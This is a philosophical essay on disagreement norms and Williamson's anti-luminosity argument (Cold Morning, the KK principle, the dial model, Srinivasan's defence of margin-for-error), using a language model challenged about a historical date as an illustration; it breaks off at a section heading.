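# Disagreement norms without transparency: the anti-luminosity argument and what it implies for language models

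## Disagreement, access and knowledge: the ideas needed

The epistemology of disagreement studies how people should change their beliefs, if at all, when they find that someone disagrees. Philosophers who work on it have mostly looked for a disagreement norm, a general rule that determines, for any dispute, whether to keep the belief, drop it or hold it with less confidence. In *Disagreement Without Transparency*, Hawthorne and Srinivasan (2013) call the search for a fully satisfying rule a vain hope, because people don't have assured access to anything, "including our own minds". They build on the work of Timothy Williamson, who denies that people who feel cold are always in a position to know that they do.

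Suppose a user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1869, and the user replies, without giving a source, that it was 1867. The model's answer is correct, but training on many texts that give the date may have left it with a reliable way of producing the answer, or it may have produced a year that suits the period, as it would for a canal that never existed, and happened to be right. It seems the model should keep its answer in the first case and should not insist on it in the second. The problem is whether any rule can determine when the model should hold and when it should yield if it cannot tell which case it is in.

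Here, a model's "belief" means only an answer that it gives and tends to repeat. Philosophers wrote the norms and definitions below for people.

### Rival norms for responding to disagreement

Most of the literature deals with epistemic peers, people who are about equally well placed to get a question right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that determine how well placed someone is, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent, attentiveness and bias. Two people can differ on every factor and still be equally well placed overall. Often one party doesn't know how the other compares, and a language model is in this position with its user. The entry suggests that this makes little difference, because if nobody can tell which of two people is heavier, the sensible decisions are the same as if they weighed the same.

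A peer can be someone who is as likely as I am to be right about a question, or someone who is as likely as I am to be right if we disagree about it. I may think that Taylor is as likely as I am to judge correctly whether the globe is warming, and still be 95 percent confident that she is the one who is wrong if she denies it. Two mathematics students are peers in the second sense if, over a long record of disputes, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong in the rest. Christensen's *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* also distinguishes being equally likely to respond rationally to the evidence from being equally likely to end up with an accurate belief. Accuracy can be enough to create pressure to revise, since a thermometer gives people reason to change their minds without being rational.

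**Conciliationism** is the view that disagreement with an apparent equal often requires lowering one's confidence. In its strict form, the Equal Weight View, a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own, so if one peer is 0.7 confident in a claim and the other 0.3, both should move to 0.5. In Christensen's standard example, two diners who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each should now find the two figures about equally likely. A diner may discount her friend's figure because the friend has drunk too much, but not because the figure is wrong, since that is the point in dispute. To follow this norm, an agent has to work out how reliable the other party is compared with herself without using the disputed reasoning. This requires self-knowledge, because an agent who cannot tell which reasoning produced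 her answer will have trouble setting it aside.

**Steadfast** views allow a person to keep her belief when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen appeals to private evidence, since one party may have an insight that she cannot pass on. Other philosophers appeal to the trust that any thinker must place in her own faculties. Richard Feldman replies with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window, and one seems to see the dean in the quad while the other sees nobody. Each has an experience that the other lacks, yet both should lose confidence. So a person who relies on private evidence to keep her belief has to detect that her evidence is better than the other party's, and she cannot establish this just from the fact that the evidence is hers.

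The **right-reasons** view is a steadfast view on which a person may keep her belief in a disagreement only if the original evidence supports it. Kelly (2006) quotes Henry Sidgwick's remark that another person's denial tends to impair one's confidence, but resists the conclusion that it always should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument starts from the evidence both parties had before they met. The dispute adds two facts: one competent person took that evidence to support the claim, and another took it to support the denial. These facts cancel out, so each party should believe whatever the original evidence supports. An agent therefore has to detect what her evidence supports, which is exactly what she and her peer disagree about. Kelly later gave up the argument because he came to think that the opposed opinions do give some reason to suspend judgment.

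**Justificationist** norms make the right response depend on how well justified the belief was before the dispute. In *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that the significance of a disagreement depends on one's degree of justified confidence and on information about one's own situation. She agrees with the conciliationist about the restaurant bill. But if a colleague says that two and two do not make four, she sees no reason to lose confidence. She knows that she is not exhausted or on medication, but she does not know this about him, so the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with him. The agent therefore has to detect both her prior justification and her own present condition.

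High prior justification does not always entitle someone to dismiss a person who disagrees. Someone who adds up the numbers on a friend's lottery ticket and finds no match has overwhelming reason to think that the ticket lost, since a million tickets are in the draw. If the friend then does the sum and shouts that she has won, it would be a mistake to dismiss her. In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong makes a similar point with the example of a man who sees his student steal a library book and then hears from a colleague that the student has an identical twin. Besong also complains that Lackey offers no way to tell very high justified confidence from moderately high, although the verdict can depend on the difference. I suspect this second complaint is more serious for an agent who has to apply the norm.

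These disputes rest on a disagreement about how much the quality of the original reasoning should matter. In one of Christensen's cases, a thinker correctly sees that a claim follows from premises she firmly accepts, a friend with an equally good record denies it, and conciliation leaves her doubting something that her own undisputed premises entail. In a contrasting case of Kelly's, the evidence supports a confidence of 0.3 in a hypothesis, but two peers misread it, arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, and split the difference at 0.8. It is hard to believe that 0.8 is now the reasonable figure. Conciliationists can answer that the response to the disagreement should be assessed separately from the resulting belief, and that a faultless response to new information can leave an old error in place. I think this answer is fair, but it limits what following the norm can achieve, since a model could respond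 perfectly to its user's objection and still be left with a badly grounded answer.

### Internalism, externalism and knowledge first

The right-reasons and justificationist norms depend on what supports a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether a thinker can always find that out by introspection and reflection. Internalists about justification hold that she can, while externalists hold that justification may depend on facts she would have to go out and investigate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* draws the same distinction for knowledge. A classic internalist theory takes knowledge to be true belief based on reasons that reflection can show to be adequate. Reliabilism, a leading externalist theory, takes knowledge to be true belief that comes from a reliable process, and finding out whether a process is reliable requires empirical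 work. For example, a birdwatcher might name warblers at a glance and nearly always be right, but have no idea how she does it or how often she succeeds. A reliabilist would say she knows which warbler she is seeing, but an internalist would first ask for her reasons.

In the Suez case, an externalist such as a reliabilist can say that the dependable model's answer is well grounded and the lucky model's is not, even if the two models would describe themselves in the same way. This preserves the distinction that seemed to matter, but the model may be unable to draw it. An internalist who goes by what reflection can reveal offers a standard the model could apply, but has to treat the two models alike if reflection reveals no difference between them.

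Williamson's own position comes from knowledge-first epistemology, which he set out in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). It explains evidence and justification in terms of knowledge, whereas philosophers had usually tried to explain knowledge in terms of belief, justification and evidence. Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, explains that on this view a person's evidence is everything she knows. Someone who sees that it is raining has that fact as part of her evidence, but someone who hallucinates rain does not, however alike the two experiences seem. Traditional epistemologists object that people must always be able to know what their evidence is, and that only inner states such as seeming to see rain could meet that demand. Williamson replies that nothing meets it, so much of his epistemology depends on the claim that people can't always know what their evidence is.

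The programme comes with a **knowledge norm of belief**, on which one should believe something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes one argument for this norm. If people should assert only what they know, and believing is a kind of inner assertion, then people should believe only what they know. Williamson also holds that belief aims at knowledge, so that "mere believing is a kind of botched knowing".

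Many philosophers find the norm too strict. Before the draw, most people would say they do not know that their lottery ticket will lose, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with believing that it will. Defenders of the parallel rule for assertion usually answer such cases by saying that a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thought she knew has broken the rule but has an excuse. This reply does not fit the lottery well, because the ticket holder is aware that she does not know. It does fit a model that gives a false date it had good reason to trust. Hawthorne and Srinivasan's proposal for disagreement, the Knowledge Disagreement Norm, belongs to the same programme, since it selects whichever response would yield knowledge.

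### Being in a position to know

The Suez case depended on what the model "can tell" about itself. Williamson's more exact notion is being **in a position to know** something, which means being able to know it now by attending to it, without new evidence. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo, 2025) quotes his account, on which a person need not already know the fact. Being physically and psychologically capable of knowing it is not enough, however, and there must also be no obstacle to knowing it. A woman absorbed in a novel while a clock ticks beside her is in a position to know that it is ticking, even though she has not thought about it. She is not in a position to know whether her neighbour's clock is ticking, because she would have to collect new evidence by going next door to listen.

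A condition is **luminous** if, in every case in which it obtains, the person in it is in a position to know that it obtains. A "case" is a possible situation of a person at a time. High blood pressure is not luminous, since people can have it for years without any sign. Toothache looks like a much better candidate, because it is hard to imagine having one and being unable to know it. A person can be in a position to know she has a toothache without thinking about her tooth, as long as nothing prevents her from knowing.

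The **KK principle**, as used here, says that knowing is luminous, meaning that whoever knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. A simpler version says that she does know that she knows it, but this seems to require people to have formed thoughts about their own knowledge. A quiz contestant who learned the capital of Australia at school might correctly answer "Canberra" while feeling that she is guessing. If she does know the answer, the principle implies that she is in a position to know that she knows it. Anyone who thinks that the contestant knows the answer but cannot tell that she knows it has to reject the principle. Someone who wants to keep the principle can say that she does not really know the answer, or that a little reflection would have shown her that she does.

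The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that internalists tend to accept KK, while externalists tend to reject it because a reliable process can be at work in a person without her knowing anything about it. Neither side has to take its usual position. In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow argue that a version of KK is compatible with reliabilism if people learn what they think about a question by considering the question rather than by examining themselves. They call this view of self-knowledge a "transparency" account, but the word has a different meaning in what follows.

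A condition is **transparent** if one is always in a position to know *whether* it obtains. Transparency is stronger than luminosity because it also covers cases in which the condition does not obtain. For example, if a person who is awake is always in a position to know that she is awake, then being awake is luminous. It is still not transparent, because a person in dreamless sleep is not in a position to know that she is not awake.

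Conversely, every transparent condition is luminous. Suppose that a condition C is transparent, and take any case in which C obtains. Because C is transparent, the person in that case is in a position to know that C obtains or in a position to know that it does not. Nobody can know a falsehood, so she is not in a position to know that C does not obtain. She is therefore in a position to know that C obtains. Since this holds in every case in which C obtains, C is luminous.

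A condition that is not luminous is therefore not transparent either, and a single case in which C obtains but the person is not in a position to know it shows that C is neither. Suppose a rule says "hold to the answer if it is well grounded, and otherwise yield". A model could always know what this rule requires of it only if being well grounded were transparent to it. If being well grounded were only luminous, a model with a well-grounded answer could know that it ought to hold to it, but a model whose answer was merely lucky might not be in a position to know that it ought to yield.

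## The argument that ordinary conditions are not luminous

In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that people who feel cold cannot always tell that they do. Feeling cold ought to be luminous if any condition is. It is a much better candidate than having a well-grounded answer, which few people would expect to detect every time. Williamson argues that the same reasoning covers nearly every condition people care about.

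### Cold Morning

A woman wakes at 6 a.m. feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays close attention to how cold or hot she feels. If someone kept asking her whether she felt cold, she would say yes firmly at first and then with more and more hesitation. After a while she would say something like "It's hard to say", then begin to deny it, and by noon deny it firmly. She warms up so gradually that she is not aware of any change over a single millisecond. We can number the moments of her morning by the millisecond, from 0 at 6 a.m. to 21,600,000 at noon.

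Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument as four claims, which come to this:

- **LUM:** If she feels cold at a moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- **MAR:** If she knows at a moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.
- **BEG:** She feels cold at moment 0.
- **END:** She does not feel cold at moment 21,600,000.

BEG and END are part of the story. LUM follows from the assumption that feeling cold is luminous, because throughout the morning she thinks about how cold she feels, so whenever she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. MAR is the premise that needs an argument.

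The four claims lead to a contradiction as follows:

1. By BEG, she feels cold at moment 0.
2. By LUM, she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold.
3. By MAR, she feels cold at moment 1.
4. By LUM again, she knows at moment 1 that she feels cold, so by MAR she feels cold at moment 2.
5. After 21,600,000 rounds of this reasoning, she feels cold at moment 21,600,000.
6. By END, she does not feel cold at moment 21,600,000.

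At least one of the claims must therefore be false. Dropping BEG or END would just change the story, so the choice is between LUM and MAR. Williamson keeps MAR and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous.

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose she last feels cold at exactly 8:30, which is moment 9,000,000. If she knew at that moment that she felt cold, then by MAR she would still feel cold at moment 9,000,001, and 8:30 would not have been the last moment. So at 8:30 she feels cold but does not know it, and since she is attending as closely as she can, she is not in a position to know it either. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, calls this a "liminal" case, meaning that the condition obtains but fails to obtain in some extremely similar case. The longer derivation does not need to name the moment at which the feeling ends.

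### Why MAR is plausible

Suppose the woman knows at some moment that she feels cold. She must then be at least fairly confident of this, on a reliable basis. One millisecond later she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis. If the feeling has gone by then, almost all of her remaining confidence is misplaced, so her earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge, even though she was right. So if she did know, she must still feel cold one millisecond later.

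The argument relies on a safety requirement, under which a person knows something only if she does not believe falsely in sufficiently similar cases. This requirement creates a margin for error just inside the boundary of a condition, where she may correctly believe that the condition holds without knowing it.

"Confidence" here cannot mean the odds at which someone would bet. Williamson imagines a series of draws, numbered 0 to 100, from a bag of 100 balls. For each draw, the number of red balls in the bag equals the number of the draw, and the rest are black. Nobody has told you the results. You would bet heavily that draw 99 was red, and you know that draw 100 was red because the bag then held only red balls. Even if draw 99 produced the one black ball, you still know that draw 100 was red, because you never believed outright that draw 99 was red, only that it very probably was.

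The woman's confidence is of another kind because it involves relying on the claim that she feels cold, for instance when she decides to fetch a sweater. She relies on the claim early in the morning and then gradually less. If she still relies on it to some degree once it is false, that counts against her reliability just before, when it was still true.

Williamson also gives a reason for tying knowledge to reliability. Suppose some hunters see a deer disappear behind a rock. To kill it, they will need true beliefs about its location for several minutes, during which it may move. If they know where it is, they are sensitive enough to its location to have a good chance of keeping track of it. Their chance is worse if they merely happen to be right. So their knowledge helps to explain a successful hunt in a way that a lucky true belief would not.

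Critics of the argument mostly attack MAR, and some suspect it of using the same trick as the ancient puzzle about baldness. A man with no hairs on his head is bald, and adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, so it seems to follow that a man with a full head of hair is bald. But if someone stipulates that "bald" means having fewer than 5,000 hairs, the premise about adding one hair is plainly false for a man with 4,999. If someone instead stipulates that "feels cold" applies up to a certain reading on a physiological instrument that the woman cannot see, her ability to tell neighbouring sensations apart is as limited as before, and the case for MAR is just as good.

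MAR also leads to no contradiction until LUM is added. Suppose that she feels cold until 8:30 and knows it until ten seconds before 8:30. Then BEG and END are true, and MAR is true at every moment of the morning, because whenever she knows that she feels cold, at least ten seconds of feeling cold remain. The premise about adding one hair, by contrast, needs no counterpart to LUM to lead from a bald man with no hair to a bald man with a full head of hair.

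### What the argument establishes

If MAR is true, then at some moment that morning the woman feels cold and is not in a position to know it. One such moment is enough to refute the claim that feeling cold is luminous.

The argument does not specify how long her ignorance lasts, because that depends on how far apart two moments can be with MAR still holding. If she knows that she feels cold only when she will still feel cold a full second later, then she does not know it at any time in her last second of feeling cold. If MAR holds only for gaps of a millisecond, the argument shows only that she does not know it during the last millisecond. Williamson uses a tiny interval because MAR is hardest to deny when the two moments are nearly identical.

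The argument also does not show that people often fail to know how they feel. Weatherson (2004) points out in *Luminous Margins* that its counterexamples are always borderline cases. It gives no reason to doubt that the woman knows at dawn that she is freezing, or that someone in agony knows that he is in pain. Showing that people are often ignorant of their own minds would require evidence about how wide their margins for error are and how often they are near a boundary. But the argument still bears on norms, because even rare failures would prevent a rule's followers from always being in a position to know what it requires.

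The woman need not be making a mistake in the liminal case either. If she believes that she feels cold, her belief is true.

The argument also does not rule out that someone could later discover that she felt cold at that moment. Suppose that scientists find a bodily variable that goes with feeling cold, and want to know which of its values count. They can include every value at which people are in a position to know that they feel cold, but this leaves out cases in which people feel cold without being in a position to know it. If they include more values, they have no way of knowing where to stop, however precise their measurements are. Williamson thinks that this makes a perfectly calibrated physiological test hard to obtain, but he leaves open whether someone could find out by other means.

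### Pain, appearances, evidence and rationality

The argument does not depend on temperature. It requires a condition that holds in some cases and not in others, a gradual change from one to the other, and a person who considers the condition throughout the change. Srinivasan's thesis describes the argument's target as conditions that come in degrees.

Pain meets these requirements, since a headache can fade over an afternoon. So does its looking to someone as though there is a purple patch ahead, because the look can fade too. If Williamson is right, boundary cases are no easier to know when they concern appearances than when they concern the world, although many philosophers have thought that people who cannot be sure there is an oasis in front of them can at least be sure that there appears to be one. He also extends the argument to meaning. Two words that are synonyms for a speaker can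 gradually stop being synonyms as a difference in tone grows into a difference in application. For part of that time, they still have the same meaning for her, but she is not in a position to know it.

The argument also applies to evidence. Williamson equates evidence with knowledge, which people gain and lose gradually, so something can be part of a person's evidence without her being in a position to know that it is. The same conclusion follows if evidence consists of appearances instead, because appearances are not luminous either.

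The argument also applies to rationality. Suppose a passenger is waiting for a train due at nine in the morning. At one minute past nine it is rational for her to believe that the train is coming, but by midnight, in an empty station, it no longer is. Her evidence gets worse very slowly in between, and if she reflects on it throughout, at some moment the belief will still be rational but she will not be in a position to know that it is. Under the right-reasons and justificationist norms, the proper response to a dispute depends on conditions such as whether a belief is rational.

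### Conditions that escape

Williamson allows a few exceptions. For example, a condition that never obtains is trivially luminous, because there is no case in which it obtains and the person is not in a position to know that it does.

Conditions that always obtain can also escape the argument, which requires a gradual change from a case in which the condition obtains to one in which it does not. Whether they are luminous depends on how they are presented. Anyone who has the concepts to formulate a simple tautology is in a position to know that it holds. An unproved mathematical truth also holds in every case, but people are not always in a position to know it. The condition that one exists might always obtain, if what counts as a case is defined narrowly enough. The condition that one is thinking about one's existence does not, because people think about it only some of the time.

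The Cold Morning argument does not apply to "eternal" conditions, which always obtain if they ever do. One example is having felt cold at midnight on New Year's Eve 1999. Someone who felt cold then will always have felt cold then, so there is no boundary for the argument to use. Most eternal conditions are still not luminous, because a person can know that one obtains and later lose any way of knowing it. The condition then still obtains, but she is no longer in a position to know that it does.

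An eternal condition can be luminous only if nobody who is in a position to know that it obtains can lose that position. Williamson's candidate for such a condition is being a particular person. Perhaps someone is always in a position to know that she is herself, even if she has forgotten her name. He mentions that a science-fiction story in which one person gradually turns into another might extend the argument to this condition, but he does not attempt the extension.

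The last exception covers conditions that a person can consider only while she is in them. One example is entertaining the thought that it is raining. A person has to entertain that thought to ask herself whether she is entertaining it, so she cannot keep asking the question while the condition gradually lapses. The argument therefore does not rule out that this condition is luminous.

Williamson calls luminous conditions "curiosities", and ordinary examples support this. A person can gradually gain or lose justification for a belief, or knowledge of a date, while continuing to consider whether they have it.

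### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Since the KK principle holds that knowing is luminous, the Cold Morning argument can be turned against it directly.

Suppose a woman watches a man walk towards her down a long road. When he is far off she cannot tell who he is, and when he reaches her she knows that he is her brother. She asks herself throughout whether she knows this. If KK is true, then whenever she knows that he is her brother, she knows that she knows it. The counterpart of MAR is that if she knows at one moment that she knows he is her brother, then she knew he was her brother a moment earlier, when he was very slightly further away. Applied repeatedly, starting from his arrival, these two claims imply that she knew who he was when he was a speck in the distance, which is false. So if the counterpart of MAR is true, there is a moment at which she knows that he is her brother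 but is not in a position to know that she knows it.

The reasoning also applies one level up, since people can gradually gain or lose the knowledge that they know something. So a person can know that she knows without being in a position to know that she knows that she knows. Williamson argues that not knowing is not luminous either, so a person may fail to know something without being in a position to know that she doesn't know it.

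The paper *Anti-luminosity* contends that Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails, but it offers its own counterexample to KK. It also claims to have a simple refutation of the view that people always know whether they feel cold. That view is close to the claim that feeling cold is transparent. A condition can be luminous without being transparent, so the refutation supports luminosity's critics less than it may seem to. De Rizzo allows that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief. So someone might be able to tell that she believes an answer even if she cannot tell that she knows it.

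An older objection to KK relies on an example rather than a series of small steps. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, takes the example from a 1966 paper by Radford. An unconfident examinee answers questions on English history and thinks he is merely guessing. His answers are correct, and they come from lessons he has completely forgotten. The details can be filled in so that it is extremely improbable, on his evidence, that he ever had such lessons or any other access to the facts. Williamson thinks the examinee may well know the history all the same. If so, he knows something even though his evidence strongly suggests that he does not.

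An internalist can deny that the examinee knows, just as they can with the quiz contestant who answers "Canberra". Williamson concedes that this weakens the example as an argument, so he looks for a case of the same kind that does not depend on an externalist's verdict about who knows what.

### A dial with one hand

His case uses an unmarked dial with a single hand that can point to any of a set of equally spaced positions. A woman looks at it from a distance and tries to judge where the hand is pointing. She can rule out positions far from the true one, but she cannot see well enough to tell neighbouring positions apart.

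Suppose she can rule out every position except the true one and the *k* nearest to it on each side. She then knows that the hand is somewhere in a band of 2*k* + 1 positions. Williamson assumes that *k* is the same wherever the hand points, that all the positions are equally likely before she looks, and that her evidence is everything she knows. The probability of a claim on her evidence is then the proportion of those 2*k* + 1 positions at which the claim is true.

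In the first case, the twelve-hour dial has 60 positions, spaced 12 minutes apart, and *k* = 1. The hand points to 4:00, so she knows that it is at 3:48, 4:00 or 4:12. On her evidence, the probability that the hand is in this band is 1.

How probable is it, on the same evidence, that she *knows* the hand is in this band? There are three possibilities to check:

- If the hand is at 4:00, she knows that it is in the band.
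- If the hand is at 4:12, she cannot rule out 4:24, which is outside the band, so she does not know that the hand is in it.
- If the hand is at 3:48, she cannot rule out 3:36, which is also outside the band, so again she does not know.

All three are equally likely on her evidence, and only one is a case in which she knows that the hand is in the band. So the probability that she knows it is 1/3, even though she does know it.

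If the dial has 600 positions instead and her eyesight is unchanged, the gap that was one position becomes ten, so *k* = 10. She still knows that the hand is between 3:48 and 4:12, but this band now contains 21 positions. If the hand were one position away from 4:00, she would be unable to rule out some position just beyond one end of the band. She therefore knows that the hand is in the band only if it is at 4:00, which is one of the 21 positions, so the probability that she knows it is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With 6,000 positions, *k* is 100 and the probability falls to 1/201, or about half a percent. In general the probability is 1/(2*k* + 1), which gets as close to zero as one likes if the positions are fine enough.

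On the 60-position dial, when the hand is at 4:00, she can rule out 4:24 but not 4:12. If the hand were at 4:12, she could not rule out 4:24. KK fails here because of this pattern. Williamson proves that in models of this type, KK fails exactly when a second possibility is open (not ruled out) from the first and a third is open from the second, but the third is not open from the first.

The low figures apply to the most precise thing she knows about the hand, and they change for less precise claims. She would know that the hand is between 3:36 and 4:24 wherever it is between 3:48 and 4:12. She can rule out every position outside that narrower range, so it is certain on her evidence that she knows the wider claim, and in the model she knows that she knows it. To know that she knows that she knows, she needs a claim that is another 12 minutes wider on each side. An agent with poor eyesight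 can therefore have some knowledge of her own knowledge, but each further level requires a less precise claim.

### Can the result be avoided?

One response is to set a higher standard for knowledge. In the model, the woman must then leave more positions open, so *k* goes up and the probability that she knows goes down further. This response avoids the problem only if the band covers the entire dial, in which case she learns nothing by looking.

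Another response is to deny that her evidence consists of everything she knows. Her evidence may then have its own margin, but the argument still works with that margin in place of *k*, as long as her evidence leaves more than one position open. If her evidence includes only how the dial looks to her, as some internalists hold, the result gets worse. Williamson builds a second model in which she knows exactly how the dial looks, and any real position of the hand is compatible with any appearance. On the internalist's account, her evidence then leaves even more positions open, and there is still only one at which she knows that the hand is in the band. So the trouble does not come from uncertainty about her own experience.

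The fixed margin is less realistic. People do not normally know exactly how good their eyesight is, and if her margin were a little smaller than it is, she might know that the hand is in the band even when it is slightly off centre. Williamson replies by putting a bound on the probability that she knows. If her margin is larger than the actual one, she does not know that the hand is in the band. If it is smaller, we can generously suppose that she always knows. If it is equal to the actual one, the probability that she knows is less than one half, as before. So if a larger and a smaller margin are equally likely, the overall probability cannot exceed one half. If *k* = 10 and each kind of deviation has a 20 percent chance, the bound is about 23 percent. This is much less striking than 4.8 percent, but she still knows something even though, on her evidence, she probably does not know it.

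Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that Williamson had not said what the woman knows. They suggested that it was something like "It is pointing somewhere in there", where "there" refers to the limits of her discrimination. Williamson answered that she has to describe the time in terms that do not depend on where the hand is, such as "between 3:48 and 4:12". A phrase that shifted with the hand would express a different claim at each position, so the comparison between positions would no longer be about one thing she knows.

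The model also assumes that the woman knows every logical consequence of what she knows. This idealisation is harmless here, because if a perfect reasoner with limited eyesight can be in this situation, reasoning less well would not help her avoid it.

### Probability and rational belief

The model poses a problem for the view that a person is justified in believing anything whose probability on her evidence is high enough. Suppose that 95 percent is enough. With *k* = 10, it is certain on the woman's evidence that the hand is between 3:48 and 4:12, and the probability that she does not know this is 20/21, or about 95.2 percent. She would then be justified in believing "The hand is between 3:48 and 4:12, and I don't know that it is". This is very hard to accept, and any higher threshold below 100 percent has the same problem, because the probability will exceed it when *k* is large enough.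 Williamson concludes that high probability is not enough for justification.

He then replaces knowledge in the model with rational belief. Rational beliefs can be false, but the woman can be sure from background information that she is not having an illusion, so her only problem is that she cannot discriminate finely. Her rational beliefs about the hand then have a margin too, and the same calculation applies. So it can be rational for her to believe something even though it is almost certain, on her evidence, that believing it is not rational.

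The same can happen with actions, if what it is rational for a person to do depends on what she knows or rationally believes. She may then be rationally required to act even though her evidence makes it almost certain that she is not required to. Williamson says that if she fails to act, she has a good excuse but not a justification.

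## Objections to the margin-for-error premise and Srinivasan's defence

The Cold Morning argument depends on MAR, the premise that if the woman knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Williamson supports MAR with a safety requirement on knowledge. Most defenders of luminosity ("luminists") accept some such requirement but deny that MAR follows from it. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan agrees that safety alone is not enough and tries to supply the missing premise.

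### The gap between safety and MAR

Srinivasan uses a requirement she calls **belief-safety**. A person knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which she believes that it does. Suppose someone looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put a screen outside showing an image of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

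Belief-safety only concerns cases in which the person has the belief. Suppose the woman last feels cold at 8:30, and one millisecond later she neither feels cold nor believes that she does. She then never has a false belief about it all morning. Belief-safety and the actual events of the morning are therefore compatible with her knowing at 8:30 that she feels cold, but MAR rules this out. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, asks what entitles Williamson to assume that the belief outlasts the feeling. Williamson sometimes adds that only beliefs held on a similar basis count, but this does not help, since a person who has lost the belief does not hold it on any basis.

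MAR does follow immediately from a stronger requirement, which Weatherson calls content-safety. It requires that what the person believes be true in all similar cases, including those where she doesn't believe it. But this requirement is too strong. Berker imagines looking at a green leaf on a nearby tree. The leaf could easily have turned brown or fallen by now, in which case he would not be seeing a green leaf. But he would have noticed the difference, so this possibility hardly prevents him from knowing what he sees.

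Content-safety also fails to rule out some lucky guesses. Suppose a man correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The sum is the same in every similar case, so his belief is content-safe, but he does not know the answer. Weatherson therefore applies the test to the belief itself, which he identifies with a state of the man's brain. That same state could easily have been the belief that the sum is 338, so the belief is unsafe. Another version requires the mechanism behind the belief to produce true beliefs in all similar cases. Neither version yields MAR without further assumptions.

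### The sorites objection

Wong (2008), in *What Williamson's anti-luminosity argument really is*, objects that MAR is the baldness puzzle in disguise. As Srinivasan presents the objection, MAR follows from two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that if the woman knows she feels cold, she feels cold. The second is that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next, which is as bad as the premise that adding one hair to a bald man leaves him bald. Srinivasan replies that this is not the only way to support MAR, and that it leaves out safety. Her reply seems right, because a true claim can follow from a false one, as "Whales live in the sea" follows from "Whales are fish, and all fish live in the sea".

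The suspicion is harder to dismiss when it concerns the link between belief-safety and MAR. Berker considers an obvious candidate for this link, a premise Srinivasan labels **BEL**: if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it one millisecond later. MAR then follows easily, because if she knows at 8:30 that she feels cold, she believes it then. By BEL she still believes it a millisecond later, and by belief-safety that later belief must be true.

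But BEL cannot be right. She believes at dawn that she feels cold, so after 21,600,000 applications of BEL she would still believe it at noon, when she feels hot and says so. If BEL were the only link, the sorites objection would succeed.

### Srinivasan's weaker premise

Srinivasan replaces BEL with a premise about what could easily have happened. According to **BEL\***, if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, there is a sufficiently similar *possible* case in which her sensations are exactly those she actually has one millisecond later, and in which she believes that she feels cold. MAR then follows in four steps:

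1. Suppose she knows at 8:30 that she feels cold. Then she believes it at 8:30.
2. By BEL\*, there is a similar possible case in which she has the sensations that she actually has one millisecond after 8:30, and believes that she feels cold.
3. By belief-safety, she really does feel cold in that possible case.
4. Her sensations there match her actual sensations one millisecond after 8:30, so she actually feels cold at that moment too.

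The woman whose belief stops exactly when the feeling does could easily have gone on believing for another millisecond. That possibility is enough to make her belief at 8:30 unsafe, so her case is not a counterexample to the margin-for-error premise.

BEL\* is plausible because people do not form beliefs at random. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes it contains a lot of them will also have some disposition to believe this of a jar with 999, seen from the same distance in the same light, even if she does not actually form the belief. Srinivasan generalises this into a premise she calls DOXDIS: if a person believes something in one situation, she has some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. To maintain that feeling cold is luminous, a luminist who accepts belief-safety would have to claim that the woman has no disposition at all to believe that she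 feels cold one millisecond after she stops feeling cold.

Berker considered a premise like BEL\* and rejected it. He argues that, by moving repeatedly from each case to a similar one, the premise can be used to show that there could be a person who feels as though she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a person is possible. Srinivasan replies that BEL\* starts only from the actual moments of the morning, so reaching this person would require further premises about the merely possible cases along the way. She also thinks the person is possible. After so many steps, the case need not resemble the original morning at all. The person might have undergone long psychological conditioning, or have accepted a theory of mind that makes her distrust everything she is inclined to think about her sensations.

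Stewart Cohen objects on different grounds, that the argument may be circular. Williamson admits that judgments about which cases are similar depend partly on judgments about who knows what. So to judge that two moments are similar enough, we may already have to judge that the woman does not know she feels cold at the first if she could be wrong about it at the second. Since she could be wrong at the second if she no longer felt cold, this amounts to assuming MAR. Srinivasan accepts that the judgments depend on each other but thinks the circle is vicious only if the luminist was already willing to deny that the two moments are similar, which seems strange when the sensations are almost identical.

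A luminist could object that the two beliefs have different bases. At 8:30 the woman's belief that she feels cold is based on her feeling cold, but a false belief a moment later would have to rest on something else. Srinivasan finds this unconvincing, and a case of Weatherson's helps to explain why. Someone correctly identifies a leopard in an area where several cheetahs have a rare mutation that makes them look like leopards. Weatherson says that if we set aside the cheetahs because a belief caused by a cheetah has a different cause, the safety requirement becomes impotent. Nearby mistakes would hardly ever count against anyone, because a mistaken belief almost always has a slightly different cause from a correct one.

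### Attacks on belief-safety

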